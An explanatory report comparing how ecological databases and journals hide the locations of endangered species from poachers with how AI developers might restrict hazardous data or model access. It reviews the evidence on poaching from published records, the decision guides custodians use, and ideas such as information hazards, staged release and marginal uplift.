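# What hiding endangered species' locations can teach about withholding hazardous AI information

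## Why do ecologists hide locations, and why compare this with AI?

Ecologists publish most of what they find, but for some species they withhold or blur the exact location. Collectors and poachers can use a published location to find the plant or animal, and so can photographers and birdwatchers, who may harm it without meaning to. Museums, wildlife agencies, journals and the big online databases of sightings have all had to decide how much to reveal, and to whom. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar decision. Some of the data they hold and some of the systems they build could help a few people do serious damage, while nearly everyone else wants them for ordinary purposes. This report examines which of the ecologists' lessons apply to AI and which are specific to protecting wild species.

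### Records of species, and who holds them

The information at issue is the occurrence record, a statement that someone found a species at a given place and time. Tulloch, Auerbach and colleagues (2018) explain in *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits of publishing biodiversity data* that the evidence can be a sighting, a verified photograph, a DNA sample, or a trace such as a nest, a burrow or droppings. Records vary greatly in how precisely they give the location. GBIF's *Occurrence Data*, a guide for people who supply such records, allows for datasets that give only a country, though ideally a record includes coordinates and a figure for their precision.

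Many of the older records are on specimen labels in museums and herbaria (collections of dried plants). Government wildlife atlases gather others from surveys and researchers. Volunteers supply a large and growing share. For Britain alone, the Biological Records Centre's *BRC Science Review* draws on more than 140 million records from volunteers and recording schemes. eBird, the bird-sighting database of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology in the United States, passed two billion observations in June 2025, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). On iNaturalist, where people post photographs and sound recordings of any wild organism, over four million accounts have added at least one verifiable observation, according to iNaturalist (2026).

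Much of this data ends up in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools what museums, agencies and citizen-science projects publish. Governments founded GBIF in 2001, following a 1999 recommendation by a working group of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. By GBIF's own account, the working group had argued that an international mechanism was needed to make biodiversity data accessible worldwide. GBIF reached one billion records in July 2018 (GBIF, *Big data for biodiversity*, 2018). According to Figueira's *GBIF Global Biodiversity Information Facility* (2026), it had 3.66 billion records by 1 April 2026, in 121,395 datasets from 2,669 publishers, and users downloaded an average of 297 billion records a month during 2025.

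Each of these records has a data custodian, the person or body that holds the exact version and decides who may see it. For most records on GBIF, the custodian is the museum or agency that supplied the record, and GBIF shows the version that supplier chose to share.

### What an exact place is good for

Conservation agencies need to know where species live, because they cannot protect a population they do not know about. This information is often missing. Tulloch and colleagues reported that one in six species assessed by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard global list of extinction risk, counted as "data deficient". They also reported that, without shared records, recent reassessments of birds found only in Bolivia or Australia would have left the status of up to two-thirds of the species examined uncertain.

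Exact records are also used to build species distribution models. These statistical models use the conditions where people have recorded a species, such as rainfall, soil or tree cover, to predict where else it can live. Tulloch and colleagues point out that the resulting maps can lead conservationists to undiscovered populations and to empty habitat that the species could colonise, but that the maps are only useful if the modeller starts from precise locations. Records can also protect species from development, because a developer or planning authority that knows a rare plant grows on a site has to take it into account. Without that knowledge, they may destroy the plant by accident.

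The same coordinates shorten a collector's search. When eBird (2017) announced its policy on sensitive species, it said that observations tied to a site help birders, researchers and conservationists but can also guide hunters and trappers to their targets. The danger depends partly on the organism. Chapman (2020), in *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data*, a guide GBIF commissioned for its data suppliers, observes that herbaria seem more willing to restrict their records than mammal or insect collections are. He suggests this is because plants stay where they are, so a good location leads to the actual plant, whereas a mammal may have moved on by the time anybody arrives. Bat roosts and falcon nests are exceptions among animals because they also stay in one place.

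Sensitive species data are records whose release would make harm to the species more likely. They overlap with records of threatened species but are not the same, because many species face threats that secrecy does not reduce. If a farmer is draining a frog's pond, hiding the pond's location does not help the frog and may well hurt it. eBird therefore leaves species off its sensitive list if their decline comes from habitat destruction or introduced predators. Chapman expects a proper list of sensitive species to be much smaller than any list of rare and threatened ones. *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution*, a set of standards for research data and code, similarly advises authors that a threatened listing does not by itself excuse them from sharing locations.

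### From library shelves to search boxes

For a long time, biologists published detailed locations without worrying much about who read them. *Do not publish* (Lindenmayer and Scheele, 2017), a short and much-discussed article in *Science*, describes what changed. Until a few decades ago, much of the information on rare species appeared in relatively obscure scientific journals. A would-be thief had to know that an article existed and find a library that carried the journal. Then publishers moved their journals online, and a push for open access removed many of the paywalls. Public reports and wildlife atlases went online too, and copies of even paywalled articles leaked.

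Scientists have had to disclose some locations. Journals and funders increasingly ask them to archive their data where others can check it. Lindenmayer and Scheele study farmland wildlife in Australia, and their research permits required them to upload their finds to open government atlases. They report that people looking for a rare lizard were trespassing on the farms soon afterwards.

In one sense nothing had become public that was not public before. What fell was the cost of searching. Someone can now ask a database for every record of one species, sort the results by date and precision, and lay them over a road map, all in an afternoon and without knowing any biology. Lindenmayer and Scheele themselves say that the risks are old and that digital access has made them much worse. Theirs is an argument by two field ecologists who had been stung, and it measures neither how often poachers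 consult published records nor how much they gain by it. But the general point, that information can be open to all and still hard to use, matters for AI as well, since a capable language model also makes scattered public knowledge easier to find and apply. (That last step is an inference; Lindenmayer and Scheele do not discuss AI.)

Custodians who hide a location usually keep the exact record and change the copy that they show. One method is coarsening, which ecologists usually call generalisation. Custodians publish a true but less precise location, such as a grid square ten kilometres across. Another is random displacement, where they publish a false point, placed at random near the true one or in the same grid cell. For example, iNaturalist shows species it treats as sensitive at a random point inside a rectangle of about 500 square kilometres that contains the true location.

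Custodians may also set access tiers, which give different classes of user different levels of detail. For example, Jackson, Burrows and colleagues withheld the coordinates of Blanding's turtles from *Predicting Road Encounter Hotspots for Infrequently Detected Species Using Opportunistic Data*, a study of where the turtles cross roads in New York State, because poachers are taking the animals for the pet trade. The state's natural heritage programme keeps the records and gives access for legitimate research, and the journal's reviewers could get the rest of the data.

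### Dual use and information hazards

Lindenmayer and Scheele call their problem a "dual use research dilemma" because the same research can do a lot of good and a lot of harm, depending on who uses it. They compare it to microbiology, where the phrase is more common. Scientists who study what makes a pathogen virulent may find something that leads to a treatment but could also help a bioterrorist. Restricting publication of the methods can hold back medicine, but governments and journals have sometimes judged the restriction worthwhile.

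The two ecologists consider their own case easier than virology. They argue that much of the information on an endangered species can be published without its location and the science will still be sound and repeatable, whereas a virology paper loses its main content if the method is removed. This is probably the most important distinction to carry over to AI, because secrecy sacrifices little when the dangerous information can be separated from the useful information. That separation may be harder in ecology than they suggest, given what Tulloch and colleagues say about maps that need precise records.

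Ecologists also look to archaeology. Archaeologists and palaeontologists have long kept site locations out of print to hinder looters and fossil dealers. Chapman cites interviews by Frank and colleagues with 62 archaeologists and zoologists. They generally wanted to share their data with colleagues but not the public, a wish many people in AI would recognise, and they knew how hard that would be to manage.

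*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplies a more general term. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, which do damage in other ways. Calling something a risk also doesn't settle whether its harms outweigh its benefits, and Bostrom says he is cataloguing harms and has not weighed them against the benefits of knowledge.

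Three of Bostrom's categories are useful here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (his example) or the coordinates of a falcon's nest. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a competent person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already known, because a person who wants to do harm has countless options and benefits from learning which ones are good. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to hide information often backfire by showing that it is worth having. By that reasoning, a "location withheld" label reveals a little, though far less than the location would.

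### The vocabulary of AI release

In AI, somebody might withhold either hazardous data or the capability of a trained model. Hazardous data, such as laboratory results that could teach a model to design a more dangerous virus, is similar to what an ecological custodian holds. A trained model's capability is less similar, because it can be used to work out new facts.

Developers can limit access to a model to different degrees. In a staged release, the developer opens a model, or a body of information, to successively wider groups so that it can watch what early users do before admitting more. With structured access, people can use a system only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, keep a log, or close an account. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone can then run or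 alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

Arguments over which of these to choose often depend on marginal uplift, the harm that a model or piece of information makes possible beyond what a wrongdoer could already do. If a poisoner could learn as much from a textbook and a search engine, a chatbot's refusal to answer protects nobody. Ecologists have reached much the same idea without using the term. Chapman's guide classes information as not sensitive if it is readily available elsewhere, and includes one entomologist's remark that professional collectors and amateur groups often know more than scientists about where rare species are.

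### What the comparison can offer

Ecologists had to fit secrecy into a culture that prizes openness, unlike armies and weapons laboratories, which have kept far more dangerous secrets but treat secrecy as normal. Lindenmayer and Scheele write that biologists must now "unlearn" parts of a publishing tradition more than 400 years old. GBIF exists to make data available, but its members worried about sensitive records from the beginning. It opened a formal process on them in 2006, and a first guide followed in 2008. GBIF introduced the 2020 edition as guidance for making such records "as available as possible and as protected as necessary". Under Chapman's principles, records should still be released by default, and whoever restricts one should document the reason and set a date to review it.

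AI researchers also publish by habit and have to deal with narrow exceptions, so they may learn more from ecologists than from a weapons laboratory. Ecologists have argued for years about how much detail to remove, how to tell an honest applicant from a thief, and what everyone else loses when data is missing. They have done this across thousands of separate institutions with no single authority over them.

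The similarity between hiding species' locations and withholding AI information is only a reason to compare them more closely. A location is one fact about one place, while a language model can answer questions that its makers never thought of. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, have warned against borrowing disclosure rules from another field without checking that the balance between attackers and defenders is the same.

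The ecologists compared themselves with virologists and archaeologists, not AI developers, and nobody seems to have examined the comparison with AI at length. Claims about what ecologists do, what they have found, or what AI researchers have argued therefore need a named source. Any step from ecology to AI without a named source is inference and deserves less confidence than the facts about either field.

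## Do poachers use published locations?

The case for secrecy depends on whether poachers use what scientists publish. Some do read the scientific literature. *Endangered by Research* (Guterman 2006), an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reports that Brazilian officials once caught smugglers carrying copies of papers by Rogerio Bertani, a tarantula specialist in São Paulo. How often this happens and how much the papers help are much harder to establish.

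To blame a publication for a loss, someone has to show that the species suffered, that the people responsible used the published location, and that they would not have found the place without it. The last condition is marginal uplift again. In most of the well-known cases, there is reasonably good evidence that the species suffered, but the evidence for the other two conditions is mainly timing or the opinion of the scientist who wrote the paper.

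### Three new species in the pet trade

A biologist who finds a new species publishes a description, which gives the species a scientific name and normally reports the type locality, the place where the specimen that defines the species came from. In *Scientific description can imperil species*, a letter to *Science*, Stuart, Rhodin and colleagues (2006) warned that such papers can do harm by advertising a novelty to hobbyists and by showing commercial collectors where to find it. Their examples were a salamander from Laos, a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti and a gecko from southern China, which all became sought-after in the pet trade soon after their descriptions appeared. Withholding the coordinates does not reduce the advertising, so it matters which of the two caused the harm in each case.

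Of the three cases, the salamander provides the best evidence about location. Bryan Stuart described it in 2002, and by 2006 he had found it for sale online. He learned that German and Japanese collectors had hired local people to take the animals from the two streams where it lives. He told Guterman that nothing about the species was in print except his own description, and he feared that the paper had led the collectors there. Mongabay's *The dark side of new species discovery*, which draws on an interview with him, calls the paper the dealers' "roadmap". This account is plausible because the salamander's range is so small and there was only one printed source, but none of the collectors seems to have confirmed it. The local people they hired may also have known the streams already. Nobody can say how far the population fell, because its original size was unknown.

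The evidence on the Roti turtle is mostly about demand. Stuart and his co-authors quoted a price of $2,000 an animal, and *Trade in live reptiles* (Auliya, Altherr and colleagues, 2016) reports that collecting has brought the turtle close to extinction in the wild. Neither fact shows how collectors found the turtles, and the island is small enough that knowing its name already gives a collector much of the location.

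### The gecko that dealers knew first

Later writers cite the third example, the gecko *Goniurosaurus luii*, most readily. Lee Grismer, who co-wrote the letter, described the species in 1999. Within months, he told Guterman, it was selling for $1,500. He had not been back to the site, but other scientists had told him it looked as if a bomb had hit it, with the rocks smashed and overturned and no geckos anywhere.

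Lukáš Kratochvíl, an ecologist at Charles University in Prague, objected in a letter to *Science*. He pointed out that hunters had already been taking the gecko for the pet trade and for local medicine, and that it had probably vanished from its type locality, where the specimen that defines the species was collected, before the description was published. Japanese geneticists had studied specimens from pet dealers before the species had a name. Even the man who collected the defining specimen, and for whom Grismer named the species, had first heard of the gecko from commercial collectors.

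Stuart and Grismer (2006) replied in the same issue. They conceded that collectors had been harvesting the gecko heavily before 1999 but stood by the example, because its price in the United States had jumped from about $500 under an older name to about $1,500 under the new one. That is a fair defence of their broader point, but it concerns advertising, an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms, and doesn't support the idea that the published location did the damage. Dealers already knew the location, so hiding the coordinates would have done little or nothing for this gecko. Captive breeding eventually did help. Kratochvíl reported that hobbyists were producing hundreds of young a year at about $40 each, and Stuart and Grismer agreed that demand for wild animals had fallen.

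Sources also disagree about where the gecko died out. Tulloch and colleagues write that poaching contributed to its local extinction in Vietnam, citing Ngo, Ziegler and colleagues (2016), *First population assessment of two cryptic Tiger Geckos (Goniurosaurus) from northern Vietnam*. But Ngo and colleagues place the loss at the type locality in southern China. They found the gecko alive in Vietnam, where they caught 15 in Cao Bang province in 2014 and estimated that about 21 lived at the site. They cite the 2006 letter for the loss in China, whereas Auliya and colleagues cite Grismer's 1999 description. If that citation is right, the gecko had disappeared from the type locality before the description was published, so its publication could not have caused the loss.

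### "Over 20" reptiles, and some trespassers

Lindenmayer and Scheele make the much larger claim that poachers have targeted over 20 newly described reptile species within months of their descriptions, possibly to the point of extinction in the wild. They do not list the species. The preceding sentence in their paper cites Auliya and colleagues, whose review draws on testimony from scientists, customs officials and conservation officers around the world.

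In their section on newly discovered and rediscovered species, Auliya and colleagues name nine that went on sale. Four of these were already known to science and had been found again or recorded in a new place. The other five include the doubtful gecko and a Tanzanian viper whose describers had deliberately left out its exact locality. More cases may exist, but these nine do not show that poachers found 20 new species through published locations.

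*Thousands of reptile species threatened by under-regulated global trade* (Marshall, Strine and Hughes, 2020) also makes a stronger version of the claim, stating that collectors using descriptions have harvested the entire wild populations of at least 21 species. This figure comes from earlier work and was not tested in the paper, so readers should not count the two numbers as independent findings.

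Lindenmayer and Scheele's own case is more modest. After their upload to a public atlas, trespassers came looking for the pink-tailed worm-lizard, an endangered species that lives around rocky outcrops. They damaged the outcrops and upset the farmers, whose trust the ecologists had spent years earning. The evidence of cause is more convincing in this case because witnesses were on the spot, the trespassers wanted this particular lizard, and the upload came first.

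But the article in *Science* does not mention anybody taking or selling a lizard. The suggestion that the trespassers were probably in the pet trade comes from a report for the Wildlife Society by Dana Kobilinsky, in which Lindenmayer also says that animals his team studies were being poached "only because location records were published". He may be right, but neither account explains how he knows that the trespassers had consulted the atlas. They could have heard about the site from neighbours, other naturalists or people who had seen the survey team at work. The case is fairly good evidence that publishing a record can bring unwelcome visitors and make researchers lose access to land, but weak evidence of harm to the species.

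### What a wider search turned up

In August 2017, Tulloch and colleagues looked for more cases by searching Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers, and sorted the results by type of threat. They found no published work that directly linked the release of data to an effect on a population of animals collected for traditional medicine or harvested for food. For other threats, they typically found a single example. In one, poachers used online archives, journals and social media to find thousands of South African succulents, which they sold to European enthusiasts. In another, a pair of painted snipe (wading birds) abandoned their nest after people shared its location and wildlife watchers disturbed them.

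Some examples of misused location data don't involve poachers. A government agency in Western Australia used researchers' tracking data on endangered white sharks to kill sharks near people. Australian landholders cleared vegetation in a panic after a government report mapped rare and threatened ecological communities. The people who misused the data in these cases were the kind who would pass most checks for legitimate access.

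Tulloch and colleagues conclude that much of the evidence is anecdotal and that few cases show a direct link between published data and a species' decline. Several of their examples come from news articles and blogs. They were arguing for more sharing, and their search was narrow because it required phrases such as "data publication" or "data sharing", which a customs officer or botanist writing about poaching might never use. Still, their conclusion fairly describes the cases above.

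### Counting new species in shops

Since 2020, researchers have tried to go beyond anecdotes by counting how many newly described species turn up for sale. Marshall and colleagues searched 151 websites that sell reptiles, in five languages, and two databases of international trade. They found 133 of the 2,437 reptile species described after 1999 in trade, or 5.5%. The 92 with a usable date first appeared an average of about eight years after they were described. Eleven had appeared by the year after their description.

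Marshall and colleagues conclude that the market is actively using descriptions to locate and capture species, but their data can't show this, because they record only when an animal was for sale. If collectors routinely used the papers to find animals, the average delay would probably be shorter than eight years. The same study found that about 36% of all reptile species are in trade, so new species are less likely to be on sale than old ones. This comparison is rough, because older species have had longer to reach the market, and Marshall and colleagues warn that sellers probably offer many new species under older names. The 11 species that reached the market quickly are more worrying, but nobody has established how collectors found them.

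The pattern for arachnids is similar but more uneven. *Searching the web builds fuller picture of arachnid trade* (Marshall, Strine and colleagues, 2022) found that only 178 of the 17,074 species described since 1999, about 1%, were in trade. Among tarantulas, which hobbyists prize, the figure was 86 of 358, or 24%. Most new species evidently attract no buyers, so a general rule about "new species" would miss that the danger is concentrated in groups such as tarantulas. Fourteen arachnid species appear to have gone on sale in the year they were described. Dealers must have had some of these before the descriptions came out, given how long it takes to organise a collecting trip and bring the animals to market.

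Altherr and Lameter (2020), in *The Rush for the Rare*, come closest to testing whether published coordinates matter. Working for the conservation group Pro Wildlife, they found 43 recently described reptiles and amphibians in the European pet trade that the main wildlife-trade treaty, CITES, did not cover. They picked ten as case studies and found that all ten original descriptions gave precise GPS coordinates. The Persian striped skink, a lizard known from two places in Tehran province, was on sale in Germany three months after its description.

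This is hard to interpret without the figure for species that never reached the market, and Altherr and Lameter had no such comparison group. They complain that many recent descriptions still include precise localities. If nearly all descriptions do, we would expect ten out of ten by chance. They also chose the ten partly because these had gone on sale soon after description, though three took about eight years to appear in their records. They acknowledge that their dates show only when a species was available at the latest, so it may have been in trade before that. Three months is enough time for somebody to read a paper and travel to Iran, but we would also expect a gap of about that length if dealers already had the skink.

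### Old species in newly published places

Some better evidence comes from newly published sites for species that scientists named long ago, because the names were already known. When scientists describe a new species, they publish its name and location together, so it is hard to tell which attracted the collectors.

The Borneo earless monitor, a lizard that scientists described in 1877, had largely escaped commercial collectors. In 2012, researchers published the first evidence that it lived in West Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo. Shortly afterwards, Auliya and colleagues report, traders from Germany and the Czech Republic were offering dozens. In 2010, scientists announced the rediscovery of a snake that nobody had seen in Vietnam since the 1930s, and a year later sellers were advertising pairs online for up to €1,650. Altherr and Lameter found the fringed leaf frog, described in 1957,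 on sale after scientists had published new records of it in 2017 and 2019.

These cases make it more likely that location information itself sometimes matters. They don't prove it, because news of a rediscovery also tells collectors that a snake they thought was extinct still exists, and roughly where. A collector could perhaps then find it by asking around. Still, for learning what publishing a location adds, these cases deserve more attention than the Chinese gecko has had.

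### When traders are ahead of the scientists

Other animals, like the gecko, reached dealers before journals described them. *Hot Trade in Cool Creatures* (Auliya 2003) reports that scientists learned of a yellow monitor lizard from the Moluccas because specimens arrived in Germany through the pet trade in 1997. In the arachnid study, Marshall and colleagues counted at least 95 apparent species on sale under makeshift names based on a colour or place, and some sellers noted that the animal was probably undescribed.

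Plant dealers can also get to a species before publication. Guterman reports that a dealer smuggled a Peruvian slipper orchid into the United States and made it available to botanists at a garden in Florida. A year later, an orchid expert visited the region where it grows and found four sites stripped bare and seven large sacks of the plants at a fifth. Publication may have increased demand for the orchid, but dealers already had a supply.

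In the aquarium trade, collectors and scientists can be on friendly terms. In the late 1980s, a collector named Chip Boyle told Richard Pyle, a fish specialist at the Bishop Museum in Honolulu, about two unfamiliar fish he had seen off Rarotonga in the Cook Islands. Boyle put Pyle up and lent him his boat. Both fish were new to science, and Pyle named one after Boyle. Pyle had no qualms about publishing the location, because the fish are abundant there and live about 300 feet down, where only divers with specialised equipment can reach them. He said that collectors who found an unusual fish nearly always let scientists have it first, even though some buyers pay $10,000 for one animal. Hiding the location from collectors would have made little sense, since a collector had supplied it.

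Taxonomy is slow, so guides, villagers and rival collectors can learn about a new species long before its description is published. *Croaking for haste* (2026), a study of frogs described between 2000 and 2023 in Melanesia, Madagascar, Ecuador and India, found that an average of 11.3 years passed between the collection of the first specimen and the publication of the description.

Secrecy can also fail. The 2011 description of the Tanzanian viper withheld its exact locality, yet Austrian and Serbian sellers were offering the snake for about €500 within the year. The Mexican "living rock" cactus *Ariocarpus bravoanus* is a more ambiguous case. Its 1992 description gave only vague details of where it grew, and thieves left it alone for a decade. By 2002, poachers had found the site and taken almost every plant. Botanists kept two further sites out of print, but when the cactus enthusiast Geoff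 Bailey visited in 2003, he and two others could not find a single plant. The vague description may have protected the cactus for ten years, or perhaps nobody was looking for it during most of that time.

### Why nobody has a clean test

An experiment could in principle settle whether poachers use published locations, but nobody is going to run it on rare animals. Journals would have to print exact coordinates for a random half of new species and vague ones for the rest, and ecologists would then compare the losses. Comparing species whose locations are already secret with those whose locations are public does not work well either, because custodians hide the species they consider most at risk. Hidden species could therefore suffer more poaching than the others even if hiding them reduced poaching.

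It is also hard to tell when secrecy has worked. If a hidden colony of orchids survives, poachers may have failed to find it, or none may have tried. Only the poachers know, and they have little reason to tell a researcher the truth. None of the trade studies above asked sellers how they had found their animals. Seizures add little evidence. In the American import records that Marshall and colleagues used, officials had seized only 0.2% of individual reptiles, and the records cover such things as species, origin and purpose, but not what information the collector had used to find the animals.

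The harm is easy to miss, so the scarcity of documented declines is not very reassuring. *Slow life history leaves endangered snake vulnerable to illegal collecting* (2021) notes that few studies have measured how taking animals for the pet trade affects wild populations, and that the effects are very hard to monitor. Official assessments can also be out of date. When Altherr and Lameter found the Kimberley death adder, a venomous Australian snake, for sale in Europe in 2018, its IUCN Red List entry said it was not known from the pet trade.

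A better study than any of these seems possible without experimenting on rare species. Researchers could record how precisely each of the 2,437 reptile descriptions gives the locality, then compare similar species (equally colourful, say, with equally small ranges) to see whether those with more precise localities reached the market sooner. Custodians' habit of hiding the species most tempting to poachers would still distort the result, but the study would at least have a comparison group.

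The evidence so far shows that some traffickers read scientific papers, and that publishing a location has probably helped some of them. The risk is most credible for a species that people will pay for, that lives in one or two accessible places, and that dealers have not yet found. The evidence does not establish the "surge in wildlife poaching" that Lindenmayer and Scheele attribute to open access. Hiding a location is a precaution against a plausible danger, but there is no basis for estimating how large that danger is or how many animals or plants secrecy has saved.

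## How do databases and journals decide what to hide?

Custodians cannot wait for proof that poachers use published locations, so many work through written questions about each species or record. Tulloch and colleagues called the 2008 edition of GBIF's guide the most comprehensive set. GBIF doesn't enforce the guide, and Chapman, who wrote the 2020 edition, regrets that fewer institutions than he had hoped wrote their own rules after the first edition.

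Many of GBIF's questions come from British freedom-of-information practice. Regulations from 2004 require public bodies in Britain to release environmental information unless doing so would harm the part of the environment it describes. Even then, they must release it if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. To help staff apply this exception, the Countryside Agencies' Open Information Network, a group of government conservation bodies, wrote *The 'Environmental Exception' and access to information on sensitive features* (2007). Chapman drew on the criteria in this guidance and on similar ones from New South Wales. GBIF's presumption of release therefore resembles the legal duty British officials already had to release information unless they could justify hiding it.

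### An orchid and a shrub

Chapman groups his questions under four headings: risk of harm, impact of harm, sensitivity of the data, and the decision on release. Two imaginary plants show how the questions work. One is an orchid that grows in two woods near a road, and collectors pay well for it. The other is a shrub that nobody collects, but builders are clearing its habitat.

To assess the risk of harm, the custodian asks whether people are harming the species, whether there is evidence of this, and whether publishing records would make the harm more likely. Suppose there is evidence that people are digging up the orchid and that builders are clearing sites where the shrub grows. A map would help someone dig up the orchid, but builders clear a site because they want to build there, whether or not a database shows the shrub. For cases like the shrub's, Chapman provides a standard statement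 that the species is at risk but that the availability of data does not affect the harm.

The answer for the shrub would be different if landowners feared restrictions. A published map prompted the Australian landholders to clear vegetation in a panic, so a custodian needs to know who is clearing vegetation and why.

Custodians also differ over how much evidence they need before hiding data. Under Chapman's guide, a custodian who finds no evidence of past harm notes this and moves on to the next question. The Open Information Network was stricter and wanted evidence that harm was probable, "not merely an assertion or feeling of harm". For example, it said that people may still fear badger baiting or egg collecting in places where it was once common but has almost died out, and that this fear does not justify secrecy. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Decision tree to determine sensitivity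 of ecological data* is more cautious and has staff consider whether a species resembles others known to be vulnerable to commercial exploitation. There is so little direct evidence about poachers that the standard of evidence a custodian chooses probably decides many cases. The Victorian test can protect a new gecko species before anyone steals one, but it also makes it easier to hide data on a hunch.

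To judge the impact of harm, the custodian considers how well the species can withstand what people do to it. A common plant can recover from an occasional theft, but an orchid with two small populations may not. The custodian also considers whether the species is equally vulnerable everywhere. British officials could release the locations where conservationists had introduced the large blue butterfly because wardens watched those sites carefully. The shrub is highly vulnerable to clearing, so it looks as sensitive as the orchid at this stage.

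The custodian then asks whether the particular record would enable someone to do harm. The orchid's exact coordinates would, but a study of its pollination probably would not. The shrub's data would not either, and Chapman classes them as not sensitive. Under the British guidance, an agency may need to hide the location of an active otter den, but not a report on otter ecology. The guidance also treats the Killarney fern differently at different stages of its life cycle. Collectors want the rare spore-producing stage but have little interest in the more common gametophyte stage, so there is little reason to hide where the gametophytes grow.

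The decision to hide data also depends on whether disclosure would damage a relationship that conservation relies on. In a British example, a landowner who feared illegal fishing threatened to stop talking to an agency if it published a salmon survey. The agency did not regard salmon as sensitive, but it withheld the survey to keep the landowner's cooperation. Another consideration is whether someone could combine the data with other sources to work out a hidden location. The dark bordered beauty, a moth that collectors prize, lives among aspen trees, so a vague map of the moth and an exact map of the aspens may together reveal where it lives.

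The custodian also asks whether the information is already public, or whether the people likely to do harm already know it. This is a question about marginal uplift, and the guides differ on what to do if the answer is yes. The Victorian Government tells staff to release data that is already public exactly as they hold it. Chapman's rule is that readily available information is not sensitive, but in his table of questions a yes only leads the custodian to note it on file and continue. "Readily" matters because a location in an obscure journal is public but hard to find. The Open Information Network partly allowed for this by not counting a document with a restricted distribution list as widely available.

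### Would secrecy itself do harm?

Before choosing how much to hide, the custodian has to consider how secrecy might harm the species. The Open Information Network gave several examples. Landowners who clear and burn fallen timber may destroy rare insects living in it if nobody has told them the insects are there. Badgers in towns often benefit from sympathetic neighbours who keep an eye on their setts. On some protected sites, damage was an offence only if it was intentional, so an owner who knew what lived there could not claim to have destroyed it by accident.

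Chapman includes this question too, but the answers in his guide do not match it. His table asks whether *withholding* the information would increase the risk of harm, but the statement for "yes" is that *releasing* it would increase the risk, and the statement for "no" is that releasing it would not. This looks like a drafting slip, and it could mislead a custodian who follows the table literally. Hiding the orchid does it no harm, so the literal answer is no, which takes the custodian straight to the last question. The most protection available there is rounding the location to about 100 metres, and a collector could easily search that much woodland. The shrub would still get the right result, because the later questions all concern harm from precise locations, but the reason on file would be wrong.

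A custodian who reads the question as Chapman presumably intended would publish the shrub's exact location and hide the orchid's. The guide lets custodians coarsen a location to one of several levels, or withhold it entirely if even a general locality could endanger the species. New South Wales, for example, releases no records of the Wollemi pine. The custodian would probably coarsen the orchid's location, unless naming the district would be enough to lead collectors to the two woods.

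Chapman wants the documented reasons to stay with the record, so that a later custodian can check whether they still apply, and an explanatory note in any field that a custodian has emptied. The review date may be soon or years away. In a survey described in his 2007 report for GBIF, 61% of data holders counted data awaiting publication as sensitive, a reason that should expire when the paper comes out. Australia's environment department reviews its datasets every two to five years. Chapman also suggests reconsidering when someone requests access, since the custodian has to look at the record anyway.

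These rules can be hard to follow, partly because in 2020 the main standard for exchanging species records had no dedicated field for the reason for a restriction or its review date. Chapman therefore told custodians to use general fields such as remarks, but when dates are entered as free text, it is hard to search for restrictions that are due for review.

### Three levels of risk, and a reply from the custodians

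Lindenmayer and Scheele proposed a simpler scheme that sorts species into three levels of risk, which authors can apply before they publish. If a species has high economic value, Lindenmayer and Scheele think withholding the information may be the only option, although researchers should still tell the relevant government agency and leave a way for legitimate users to get the data. At moderate risk, authors might publish only a very broad location. At low risk, they can publish everything. Lindenmayer and Scheele like this kind of self-censorship because authors can adopt it without waiting for every journal and database to agree on a policy.

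Lindenmayer and Scheele accept that openness has benefits, such as providing evidence against a damaging development, and say that authors should weigh these. But their high-risk category depends mostly on price, and their example of a species with high economic value is the Chinese gecko, whose locations dealers already knew. Asking what likely wrongdoers already know, as Chapman does, would have exposed this problem, but Lindenmayer and Scheele don't include such a question.

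*Science* soon published a reply by Lowe, Smyth and colleagues, *Publish openly but responsibly* (2017). Tulloch and colleagues later cited the letter for the point that sharing data helps by leaving fewer species data deficient. Several of the people involved managed data. An article by Lowe, Smyth and two colleagues for *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public, also lists people from Australian state environment departments, the National Herbarium of New South Wales and the Atlas of Living Australia, the country's main biodiversity database.

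The two sides agreed about the most obvious cases. TERN, an Australian network that manages ecological data, quoted the ecologist Scott Thompson as saying that everyone agrees on keeping data about "highly collectable" rare species away from poachers. He also said that when data about other species is hidden, those species can miss out on conservation funding because too little is known about them. The two sides disagreed about what to do by default with the many species that collectors do not particularly want.

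The teams also overlapped. Lindenmayer, Ehmke and Scheele (2017) responded to Lowe and colleagues. A year later, Glenn Ehmke of the conservation group BirdLife Australia and Anita Smyth, one of Lowe's co-authors, were both co-authors of the decision tree by Tulloch and colleagues.

### Could guards or fences make openness safe?

Like Lindenmayer and Scheele, Tulloch and colleagues first consider how valuable a species is and how easily people can reach it. They also ask whether the species is, or could be, protected well enough to make publication safe, which the three risk levels leave out. A fence, a closed reserve or an enforceable rule might be enough. If so, they recommend publishing, because openness may bring further benefits. Otherwise, the custodian can hide the location, the species' name, or both.

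They worked through four examples, one of which changed over time.

| Species | Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Night parrot, Australia, 2013 | One known population, which birdwatchers or poachers might disturb | Publish the name, hide the location |
| Night parrot, 2018 | The government has closed the discovery site, and trespassers risk prison | Publish |
| Reef fish that gather to spawn, Pacific Ocean | Fishing crews can easily find and exploit the groups, and some sites have no protection | Hide both name and location |
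| Vangunu giant rat, Solomon Islands | No market for the animal, a remote site, and a forest at risk from logging | Publish |
| *Rafflesia*, a giant parasitic flower, Malaysia | Visitors can reach and damage the plants, which mostly grow outside protected areas | Publish the location, hide the name |

The recommendation for *Rafflesia* is to publish a location without saying what lives there. This is meant to tell planners that the site deserves protection while giving visitors less reason to go there.

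The night parrot is their best example of secrecy that ends once it is no longer needed. Few people had access to the bird's location or to recordings of its call until Queensland closed the site in 2016. Researchers then released the call and information about the parrot's habitat, and people using the recording found at least three more populations. Despite the recommendation to publish, iNaturalist was still obscuring the parrot's location in Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory when a user reviewed its hidden Australian species some years later. This may well be sensible, since closing one site does not protect parrots at another.

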